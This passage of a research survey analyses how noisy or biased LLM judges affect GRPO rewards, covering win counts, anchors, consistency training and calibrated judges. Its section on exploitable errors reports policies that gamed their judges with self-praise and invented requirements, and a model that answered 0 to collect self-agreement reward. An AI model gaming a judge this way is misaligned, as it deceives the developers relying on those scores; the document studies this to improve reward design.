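A judge's random errors mostly slow training, while errors it repeats can push the policy in the wrong direction. How much harm the random errors do depends on how the developer turns verdicts into rewards and whether GRPO divides those rewards by the group's standard deviation.

### Random errors in a win count

Suppose eight responses have a true order, and the judge gets each of the 28 verdicts wrong independently with probability $f$. A response that deserves to beat $k$ of the other seven then wins, on average,

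$$(1-f)\,k + f\,(7-k) = 7f + (1-2f)\,k$$

comparisons. The term $7f$ is the same for every response, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. What remains is the true win count multiplied by $1-2f$. At the error rate of 13.6% used earlier, a gap of one win shrinks to 0.73 wins on average. At 50% the gap disappears, and above 50% it reverses.

Dividing by the standard deviation undoes much of this shrinkage. Win counts of 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 have a standard deviation of 2.29. An error rate of 13.6% brings the counts closer together and lowers their standard deviation to about 1.90, so GRPO divides the smaller gaps by a smaller number. The best response's average advantage falls from 1.53 to about 1.34, a loss of 12% rather than 27%.

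The larger problem is variance. After division by the group's standard deviation, the average squared advantage in a group is always 1. If the verdicts are flawless, all of it reflects differences in quality, but at an error rate of 13.6%, about 23% of it is noise. Taking three votes per pair lowers the error rate to 5.0% and the noise to about 7%. Random errors raise a response's advantage as often as they lower it, so they tend to cancel out over many prompts, but the policy needs more prompts to learn the same thing.

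When the reward is a win count, eight responses always share 28 wins, however good they are, so the policy can't raise its average reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO still learns from such rewards, because it makes a response more likely when it does better than the rest of its group. For groups of $K$ responses, it amplifies the reward by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, a 14% increase for eight. They criticize this competition because it weakens bonuses for diverse responses, and they propose crediting each response with its effect on the whole group's reward instead. By their formula, this alternative would learn nothing from win counts, because their total is fixed.

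### When the responses are equally good

Now suppose that the eight responses are equally good and every verdict is a coin toss. The win counts might be 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Their standard deviation is 1.32, which is typical for coin tosses.

| Wins | Number of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.13 |

The luckiest response gets an advantage of 1.89, which is higher than the 1.53 that the best of eight clearly different responses gets when every verdict is correct. GRPO gives the luckiest response's group as much weight as any other, although that group contains no information about quality.

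Taking the majority of nine votes doesn't help when each vote is a coin toss, because the majority is just as random. Averaging the nine votes on each pair, instead of counting only the winner, reduces the standard deviation of the win counts from 1.32 to 0.44. But if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are as large as before, so averaging helps here only if the developer also omits the division.

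*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. When eight responses are scored by win count with no ties, their rewards can't all be equal, even if the responses are equally good, because the average is 3.5 wins and each response wins a whole number of comparisons. A rule that drops groups with identical rewards would therefore never drop a group of eight equally good responses scored this way.

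If the judge can declare ties, each worth half a win, responses can receive equal rewards. When it calls every pair a tie, all eight responses score 3.5 and the group has no effect. If it instead calls 27 pairs ties and picks a winner in the last one by chance, the scores are 4, 3 and six of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Dividing by that standard deviation gives the two responses in the last pair advantages of 2 and −2. Without the division, their advantages would be only 0.5 and −0.5, so ties are safer without it.

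A developer could also drop groups in which the win counts are too close together. For eight responses without ties, the variance of the win counts is $5.25 - T/4$, where $T$ is the number of cycles, so this is the same as dropping groups with many cycles. Verdicts decided by coin toss produce 14 cycles on average, compared with 6.6 for a judge that is wrong 13.6% of the time. Dropping groups with more than about ten cycles would remove most of the useless groups, but also some useful ones.

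Omitting the division is simpler, but it only reduces the influence of a group of coin tosses. The group's advantages are still about 58% as large as those of a clearly ordered group (1.32 compared with 2.29).

### Evidence on the division

Most experiments on omitting the division by the standard deviation use scores for single responses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests the earlier point that this division can enlarge noise, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without it, using a discriminative reward model. Omitting the division raised the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on mathematics, where the rewards were noiseless right-or-wrong checks.

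The reward model was discriminative, so its errors didn't change between runs. The argument also applies to chance errors, but the gain may differ in size for pairwise verdicts.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the squared error in GRPO's estimate of how to update the policy, which is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. If the standard deviation halves while the noise stays the same, this minimum quadruples. It can grow without limit when responses are scored individually, because their scores can be almost identical. Win counts can't get that close together if ties aren't allowed. With win counts, most of the damage happens before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, when the judge has to pick a winner between two equal responses.

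In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the same problem as a reason to compare responses rather than score them separately. As a policy improves, its responses become more alike, and a judge that scores them separately may put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. When the researchers scored one example group repeatedly, the scores varied between runs about as much as they varied between responses. They therefore rank the responses in a tournament, judging each pair in both orders. This helps if the judge can detect differences in a direct comparison that its separate scores miss, but the tournament produces a ranking even when there are no differences to detect.

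The division can also give too much weight to a minor part of the reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small extra reward for accurate predictions. When every attempt in a group failed at the main task, most of the variation came from this extra reward, and the division enlarged it. Training collapsed with the division but not when the researchers only subtracted the mean. Similarly, when rewards are based on anchor responses and all the responses lose to every anchor, a tiny penalty for length could determine all the advantages.

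*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software engineering agents, takes a different approach to near-ties. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to pairwise verdicts, standardizes them to $z_i$, and then applies

$$u_i = \text{sign}(z_i)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(|z_i|-\delta,\,0)}{\tau}\right).$$

Scores within $\delta$ of the middle become zero. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, for example, a score of 0.4 becomes 0 and a score of 1.5 becomes 0.76. This keeps small differences near the middle of a group from affecting training. But because the scores are standardized first, even a group with random verdicts has responses far from the middle, and those still get nonzero rewards.

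### Studies of right-or-wrong rewards

Most research on GRPO with noisy rewards concerns tasks with right and wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors in checking only slow learning down or can change its outcome. Let $J$ be the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. They show that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

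$$\frac{J}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs with artificial errors in the rewards, and learning reversed at about $J = 0$, as predicted.

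If the checker makes both kinds of error at rate $f$, then $J = 1-2f$, the same factor as for win counts. With win counts, noise lowers the standard deviation, so dividing by it makes up for some of the loss. But on hard problems with right-or-wrong rewards, noise raises the standard deviation, so the division adds to the loss. Suppose only 10% of the policy's answers are right. With perfect checking, the standard deviation is 0.30 and the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 3.33. With an error rate of 13.6%, the checker accepts 21% of answers, the standard deviation rises to 0.41, and the gap falls to 1.79. The gap shrinks by 46%, compared with 27% if the standard deviation had stayed the same.

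Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns, not where it ends up, but the slowdown can be large. Late in training with a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to the inverse square of training time, so reducing it tenfold requires about 3.2 times as much training. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the share falls only in inverse proportion to training time, and the same reduction requires ten times as much.

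Their model applies most directly to a reward based on one verdict against one anchor, if "right" means that the response deserves to beat the anchor. It also assumes that the checker accepts every kind of wrong answer equally often. A real judge could have a positive $J$ overall and still prefer one kind of bad response.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how the pattern of errors affects training. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, scored each program by the fraction of three unit tests it passed, and corrupted the results in several ways. The table shows the final scores on uncorrupted tests for models trained with a 10% error rate.

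| Type of error | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group reversed together | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test reversed for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests reversed for individual programs | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Individual results reversed | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Reversing all the verdicts in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times its correct value, and the relative sizes stay the same. Independent errors change which programs appear better than others in the same group, and they did more harm in this test. But most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

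Whole-group reversals did the least harm in the paper's experiments. With Qwen3 8B, error rates of up to 20% lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point, and 30% lowered it by about 2 points. Even at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance fell substantially at 40%. Independent mistakes by a pairwise judge are more like the errors in the last two rows, because they change the order within a group. The judge would have to reverse all 28 verdicts together to produce a whole-group reversal. None of these experiments added controlled errors to pairwise verdicts, so the results at 20% and 30% shouldn't be applied to them.

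### A wide spread of rewards is not always noise

Noise increases the variance of the updates, but learning requires variation in the rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the bound.

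An experiment tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a strong reward model as a substitute for human opinion. One reward model ranked every pair as the substitute did but gave scores that were closer together. The Pythia model improved more slowly with it than with reward models that were right on only 59–66% of pairs of the Pythia model's own responses. Across the reward models, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those pairs. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with improvement, at 0.94.

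These results don't mean that developers should want noisier verdicts. Each reward model in the experiment gave a response the same score every time, so a wide spread in scores meant that the model distinguished between responses. When verdicts are sampled, some of the spread comes from chance. If eight equally good responses are all compared with one another and each verdict is a coin toss, the win counts have a variance of 1.75 even though every response has the same expected win count. The main experiments also used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel much of the effect of compressing the scores.

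### Errors that the policy can exploit

Suppose the worst of eight responses praises itself, and the judge prefers it every time for that reason. The response gets seven wins instead of none, and an advantage of 1.53 instead of −1.53. Seven of the group's 28 verdicts are wrong, so if one group in ten contains such a response, the judge's overall error rate is only 2.5%. But each of these errors reinforces self-praise, so such responses become more common and the error rate rises. Voting wouldn't help, because the judge makes the same error every time, and the verdicts would contain no cycles from which the developer could notice the problem.

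Liu and colleagues saw something like this with pairwise judges. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, one with reasoning and one without. The reasoning judge agreed with the larger model on 94.8% of pairs, and the other judge on 90.0%. They then used each judge to reward a Llama-3.1-8B policy, based on the share of comparisons each response won within its group.

The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge learned to write responses that this judge rated highly but gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. The policy trained with the reasoning judge also got high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, and on Arena-Hard v2 it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It got these scores by writing text aimed at the judge, including invented requirements and praise for its own response, which also misled GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge. A judge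 that is right on 94.8% of ordinary pairs can therefore be wrong about most of the responses a policy eventually learns to write.

Plesner and colleagues found a similar pattern when a language model predicted whether programs would pass their tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's rewards kept rising while its true score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 from real tests. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates.

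The form of the reward may affect how easily a policy exploits it. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained image generators on one reward model's scores, and also on the same scores converted into win rates within each group. Training on the scores themselves made the images drift toward a dark style, and training on the win rates greatly reduced this drift. But win rates don't prevent exploitation altogether, as Liu and colleagues' experiment shows.

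### RRC: rewards from rankings

*RRC*, published in August 2026, tests the form of the reward directly with pairwise judges. Wang and colleagues begin with two properties a reward $r$ should have: order preservation, meaning that a better response gets a higher reward, and margin awareness, meaning that the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in quality.

They propose two ways to construct the reward. The first is a response's win count within its group, multiplied by a scaling factor $\alpha$. The second counts the wins of each response $o_i$ against $n$ anchor responses $a_1, \dots, a_n$, written in advance by a fixed reference model:

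$$r(o_i) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ a_k],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the judge prefers $o_i$ and 0 otherwise.

Counting wins probably doesn't satisfy margin awareness, although the researchers say it satisfies both properties. If all the verdicts are correct, eight responses get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they are nearly equal or very different. Win counts reflect the size of a difference only when the judge is inconsistent on close pairs, so that two similar responses get similar numbers of wins on average. Majority voting removes some of that information. The published algorithm removes the rest because it ranks all the responses and bases each reward on rank, so the top response gets the same reward however narrowly it won.

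Comparing each response with a set of anchor responses can work better. Two responses of similar quality usually beat the same anchors and get the same reward, while a much better response beats several more. This works only if the anchors vary in quality and the policy's responses don't already beat them all.

#### How the researchers tested it

Wang and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters as judges on 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, using people's written feedback as example reasoning. The main policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they first fine-tuned on 6,000 examples and then trained with GRPO on 7,500. Each prompt had eight responses and, for the second method, eight anchors. They assigned responses to slots A and B at random, set $\alpha$ to 0.1, and kept the checkpoint that did best on 500 validation prompts.

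The baseline reward was the token probability that the judge gave to a response after comparing it with one reference, the policy's own greedy response. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before it answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
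| Discriminative model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Win count | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Win count, 8 votes and cycle repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

On AlpacaEval2, switching from token probabilities to anchors added 3.6 points, and taking eight votes added another 1.9, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the switch. Language models judge the responses on the three chat benchmarks, so some of the gains there could come from responses that appeal to such judges in general. The higher scores on MATH-500 are harder to explain that way, because its problems have known answers.

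#### Form, votes and cycle repair

The gain from the new form of reward is fairly consistent. Without voting, anchors beat token probabilities on AlpacaEval2 by 2.9 to 4.7 points in all six tested combinations of policy, judge size and reasoning setting. The policies included Qwen2.5-7B.

Some of this gain might come from calling the judge more often, since the baseline makes only one comparison per response. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the baseline with more calls. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, a majority vote over repeated comparisons with the single reference raised the baseline's AlpacaEval2 score from 31.4 to 32.8, while averaging the probabilities gave 30.1. Anchors scored 35.8 and win counts 36.4. The paper says that all the methods used the same number of calls, but anchors and win counts need different numbers, so the match can't be exact for both. Even so, comparing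 a response with several opponents seems more useful than repeating one comparison.

The evidence for voting is weaker. With anchors, eight votes changed the AlpacaEval2 score by between −0.4 and 2.1 points across the six combinations. Over both methods and all five benchmarks, voting raised 56 of 60 scores and lowered four, so a small benefit is likely, although the 60 scores come from only 12 pairs of training runs. In a separate test, the gains got smaller as votes were added. More anchors also helped at first, but 256 were no better than a much smaller number and sometimes slightly worse.

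For win counts, the paper doesn't separate the effect of voting from that of cycle repair, the greedy procedure that turns conflicting verdicts into a single order. In an ablation, removing the repair lowered AlpacaEval2 scores by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 with the 8-billion-parameter one. But adding voting and repair together had raised the score with the larger judge by only 1.3. If the ablation started from the version with voting, voting without repair scored 38.1, slightly below the 38.7 for a single vote. Differences of this size are more likely to be partly chance than a sign that voting does harm.

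The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a plain win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. Comparing two policies on the same prompts reduces this error, but variation between training runs could add to it. The 3.6-point gain from anchors is believable because it recurs across settings. Repeated runs are needed to confirm the effects of voting and cycle repair.

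Eight votes can also tie, and on an evenly matched pair they split four to four 27% of the time. The anchor algorithm counts a tie as a win for the policy's response. Cycle repair with win counts appears to favor whichever response the program lists first. Seven or nine votes would prevent ties.

Another ablation varied the scaling factor $\alpha$. Scores were stable between 0.05 and 0.5 and fell above 1, which the researchers attribute to amplified noise. But GRPO's division cancels any factor that multiplies every reward. A better explanation may be the separate, unscaled reward of 1 that reasoning policies get for using the required format. This reward matters when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the ranking reward runs from 0 to 0.7, but has little effect when $\alpha$ is 10 and the ranking reward runs from 0 to 70.

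#### What anchors cost

Comparing $m$ responses with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ calls, so eight anchors take fewer calls than comparing all pairs only when a group has more than 17 responses. Wang and colleagues present anchors as needing less computation, but their main experiments use eight responses and eight anchors, which takes 64 calls, compared with 28 for all pairs. With eight votes per comparison, the anchors take 512 calls.

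The reported training times didn't rise in proportion to the number of judge calls. Training took 10.5 hours with token probabilities, 13.2 with win counts and 10.6 with anchors. With eight votes, win counts took 15.2 hours and anchors took 11.8. One possible reason is that the judge can compare a response with ready-made anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it, whereas a comparison between two new responses has to wait for both. The judges also ran on eight separate graphics processors while the policy trained, so part of their running time didn't add to the total. On that hardware, eight times as many anchor comparisons added only 1.2 hours, so the extra votes could be worthwhile for a developer with similar spare capacity even if their benefit is small.

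## Can a judge be made steadier, or made to say how sure it is?

A developer who wants a more reliable judge can try to make it give the same verdict every time it compares the same pair, and to make its output show which pairs are close. These aims conflict if the judge outputs only a letter. If people choose A 55% of the time, the steadiest judge returns A on every run, just as it would if everyone chose A. A judge that reports a probability can meet both aims by giving A a probability of 0.55 every time.

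### Steady but wrong

The simplest way to reduce contradictions is to reward the judge for agreeing with its own majority verdict, which requires no labels. But this also entrenches any error the judge makes on most runs. The judge in the earlier voting example was usually right on 60% of pairs and usually wrong on the rest. After such training, it would never contradict itself, but its accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%.

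Models that solve problems show the same effect. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the model's most likely answer toward a probability of 1, whether or not it is correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward for self-agreement suddenly jumped during long training runs while accuracy on separate test problems collapsed. In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems. On one problem, its reasoning had already reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it still answered 0 and received the full reward because every run agreed.

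Encouraging the model to try other answers doesn't solve this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer among the samples but can't correct a wrong majority.

*ConsistRM* (2026) trains a generative reward model on its own labels, which combine its current verdicts with an average of its labels from earlier rounds. Averaging makes the labels less dependent on chance in any one round, but it doesn't remove a bias that is present in every round, such as a preference for longer responses.

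### Rewarding the judge only when both orders are right

Rewarding consistency is safer if the verdict also has to be correct. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama models as reasoning judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs. For chat prompts, the worse response was a language model's answer to a distorted version of the prompt, and for mathematics, it was a response with a wrong final answer. This gave them a label for every pair without asking people.

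Both orders of each pair go into the same training batch. The ordinary reward gives the judge 1 for each correct verdict, while the consistency reward gives 1 only if the judge is right in both orders.

The earlier judge picks the better response on 90% of runs when that response comes first and on 40% when it comes second. Its ordinary reward averages 0.65, and an improvement of 10 percentage points in either order adds 0.05. If the runs are independent, its consistency reward averages 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The same improvement adds 0.09 to this reward in the weaker order and 0.04 in the stronger one, so the judge gains most by improving in the order where it does worse.

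The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter judges on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 response pairs with checkable answers. "Flips" are verdicts that change when the two responses swap places.

| Training | PPE: average accuracy | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
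| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On PPE, training on both orders did not reduce flips by itself, but adding the consistency reward reduced them by about 8 percentage points. Average accuracy did not improve, however. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by about 5 points, but the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, from at most 24% to 27%. The results look better on JudgeBench, but the gain of 3.4 points there amounts to only 12 of 350 pairs.

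The main results that Whitehouse and colleagues report for their 8-billion-parameter judge match those of the version without the consistency reward. Using a larger judge helped more than adding the reward. A 70-billion-parameter judge trained on both orders, also without the consistency reward, changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE pairs when the responses were swapped and was right in both orders on 61.2%.

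These tests used greedy decoding, so they measure sensitivity to order, not repeatability. There is indirect evidence that the trained judges still vary between runs. A majority vote over 32 sampled runs raised accuracy on PPE from 59.2% to 61.9% for the smaller judge and from 72.9% to 73.7% for the larger one, which could not have happened if every run had returned the greedy verdict.

The researchers also trained a judge that scores each response separately, so order can't matter. They rewarded it when it gave the better response the higher score. The small version was right on 53.8% of PPE pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. The researchers consider this better than the pairwise judge, which was right in both orders on only 43.9%. But if ties count as half right, the separate scores are 58.5% accurate, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average accuracy. On this benchmark, scoring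 separately mostly replaced contradictions with a smaller number of ties and more outright errors.

*MJ1* (2026) extends the consistency reward to multimodal judges, which handle more than text. During training, a program takes the judge's notes on the two responses, swaps the labels A and B throughout, and discards the original evaluation and scores. The judge then reaches a new verdict from the same evidence in the opposite order.

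### Rewarding the justification

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and a bad reason may not hold up when the order or wording changes. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore train judges on the quality of their reasoning as well as on their verdicts. They treat each reasoning trace as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be enough to support the verdict, and score it from 0 to 1 in three ways:

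- Soundness measures whether the responses support the judge's claims and whether its conclusions follow from them. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage measures whether the trace addresses the differences that matter. A separate language model lists these without seeing the trace or the verdict.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims would still justify the verdict if every unresolved criterion favored the other response.

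For a coding or science question, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the verdict is for A, but the trace establishes only that A is more correct. The remaining 0.60 counts against the verdict, so the margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which converts to a decision-support score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trace also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score is 0.65.

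The quality score $Q$ is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. With $O$ equal to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, the total is

$$\frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}.$$

A correct verdict scores at least 0.67 and an incorrect one at most 0.33, so good reasoning never makes up for a wrong verdict.

In one example, the question is how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion meters. Response A gives the correct answer of 6.62 hours, and Response B gives about five minutes. Two sampled judgments both chose A, so a reward based only on the verdict would have been the same for each. But one judgment called B's answer factually correct and preferred A mainly for its presentation. That judgment received a quality score of 0.49, while the one that identified B's error received 0.98.

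The researchers used these scores to select training examples, not as a reward during reinforcement learning. They sampled eight judgments per pair of responses from existing models, then trained the judge to raise the probability of the better judgment in a comparison relative to the worse one. About 3,000 of the 8,000 comparisons came from pairs on which all eight verdicts were correct and only the reasoning differed.

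On the HelpSteer3 test set, the trained Llama judge, with 8 billion parameters, gave the same verdict in both orders on 74.2% of pairs, up from 61.2%, and was right in both orders on 60.0%, up from 45.2%. For a Qwen judge of the same size, agreement rose from 67.9% to 81.4% and correctness in both orders from 53.6% to 62.9%. The difference between the two figures is the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same wrong verdict in both orders. This share fell from 16.0% to 14.2% for Llama but rose from 14.3% to 18.5% for Qwen, so again some of the gain in Qwen's consistency came from pairs it got wrong in both orders.

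Those comparisons are with untrained models. A better test of the reasoning score is to start with training based only on verdicts and add the comparisons between correct judgments. This raised the share of pairs the Llama judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, even though the training never rewarded agreement between orders.

Sun and colleagues never ran a judge several times on the same pair in the same order, so they did not measure repeatability. They ran Qwen at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its disagreements between orders may have been due to chance. The scores also depend on other language models' judgments. GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important differences, found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had marked.

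### Getting a usable measure of doubt

Token probabilities are often overconfident, especially after a reasoning trace. The judge can instead be asked to write down a probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two methods on 490 pairs. When the token probability for response A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time. When the written probability averaged 0.88, A was better 76% of the time. Across five ranges of probability, the average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones. Written probabilities could still be well off, as when they were around 0.69 and A was better only 46% of the time.

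A badly calibrated confidence score can still show which verdicts are least reliable. *CAMEL* (2026) measures confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdict letters, and finds that accuracy rises sharply as the gap widens. The judge first outputs a letter and writes out its reasoning only when the gap is small, so the extra computation goes mainly to hard pairs.

*SCOPE* (2026) also takes position bias into account. It averages the judge's probability that a response is better over both orders, and treats an average near 0.5 as doubt. A judge that gives a response 0.95 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second looks confident both times, but the average is 0.525. That average marks the verdict as unreliable, although it can't show whether the two responses are close in quality or the judge is biased.

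### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use a probability directly as the reward for training a policy. Unlike the other judges here, their reward model assesses one response at a time and writes no reasoning trace. It is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. For mathematics, the question is whether the response's final answer is correct. The model computes these probabilities without sampling, so in principle they are the same on every run.

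The method has three steps. The model answers the question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the program averages the two probabilities to get $p$. It then corrects $p$ with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, which gave $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, and kept them fixed during training. With these values, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71, and 0.50 becomes 0.36.

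They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and checked the reward against the correct answers throughout. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten ranges and averaged the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers. Over 25,600 responses, the error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a similar judge that used the ordinary token probabilities of the same base model, with the same averaging and correction.

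| Reward | Policy's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated probability | 76.8% |
| Checking against the correct answer | 76.9% |

The calibrated reward trained the policy about as well as the answer key did, without using the key. This doesn't show that better calibration produced a better policy, because the calibrated reward's lead over token probabilities was only 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1) and each reward had only one training run. The difference was small partly because all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of groups, which left little for a better reward to distinguish.

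Agnihotri and Kapoor also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have magnified tiny differences in reward between eight answers that are all probably wrong.

Calibration depended on the kind of problem. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when it was trained with the answer key. On code, when the model's raw probability was above 0.9, the answer was right only 74% of the time. A developer therefore needs new labels whenever the task or its difficulty changes. For open-ended responses, those labels would have to come from people, who often disagree.

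### Gnani's judge

The Indian company Gnani.AI built a pairwise judge that tries to get both the verdict and its strength right. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a judge based on Google's Gemma 4 model. It reasons about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score, and then ranks one above the other, with no ties allowed. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 262,834 examples and showed every pair in both orders. Its reward has several parts:

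| Part of the output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ranking favors the right response | +4 |
| Distance of the ranking and scores from the labels | A penalty that grows with the distance |
| Scores and ranking contradict each other | −0.5 |
| No readable verdict | −8 |

If $d_r$ is the error in the ranking and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the errors in the two scores, the penalty for distance is

$$1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r) + 0.6\,[H_1(d_1)+H_1(d_2)].$$

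$H_\delta$ is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to $\delta$ and grows linearly beyond that, so one very large error doesn't dominate the total.

Suppose the labels are scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3, which in HelpSteer3's format means the first response is slightly better. A judge that matches them exactly gets 4. One that exaggerates, with scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1, gets 4 − 2.25 − 0.6 = 1.15. One that narrowly picks the wrong response, with scores of 3 and 4 and a ranking of 4, gets −1.2. The judge therefore loses reward for overstating a small difference, whereas a reward of 1 or 0 for the verdict would not penalize this.

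Raj and colleagues call the distance penalty "calibration", which usually means that a judge is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The penalty instead measures how close the scores are to the labels. A developer can still see from a mild ranking that the judge rated the two responses as close.

In 78% of training groups, all the sampled verdicts favored the same response. The judge would have learned nothing from these groups if the reward had depended on the verdict alone, but the distance penalty still separates outputs with good estimates of the preference's strength from those with worse ones.

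These groups are also why the researchers subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would make a small misjudgment of strength count as much as a wrong verdict. Suppose seven of eight outputs match the labels and earn 4, while the last misses the ranking by one step and earns 3.4. Its advantage is −0.53 without the division and −2.65 with it. If the last output had picked the wrong response and earned −1.2, its advantage would be −4.55 without the division and still −2.65 with it.

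The 78% figure also gives rare evidence of how often a trained pairwise judge contradicts itself. If each group had eight verdicts, two runs on the same pair would disagree between 5.5% and 12.6% of the time, depending on how the verdicts split in the 22% of groups that were not unanimous. The judge was still being trained, so the finished version may disagree with itself more or less often.

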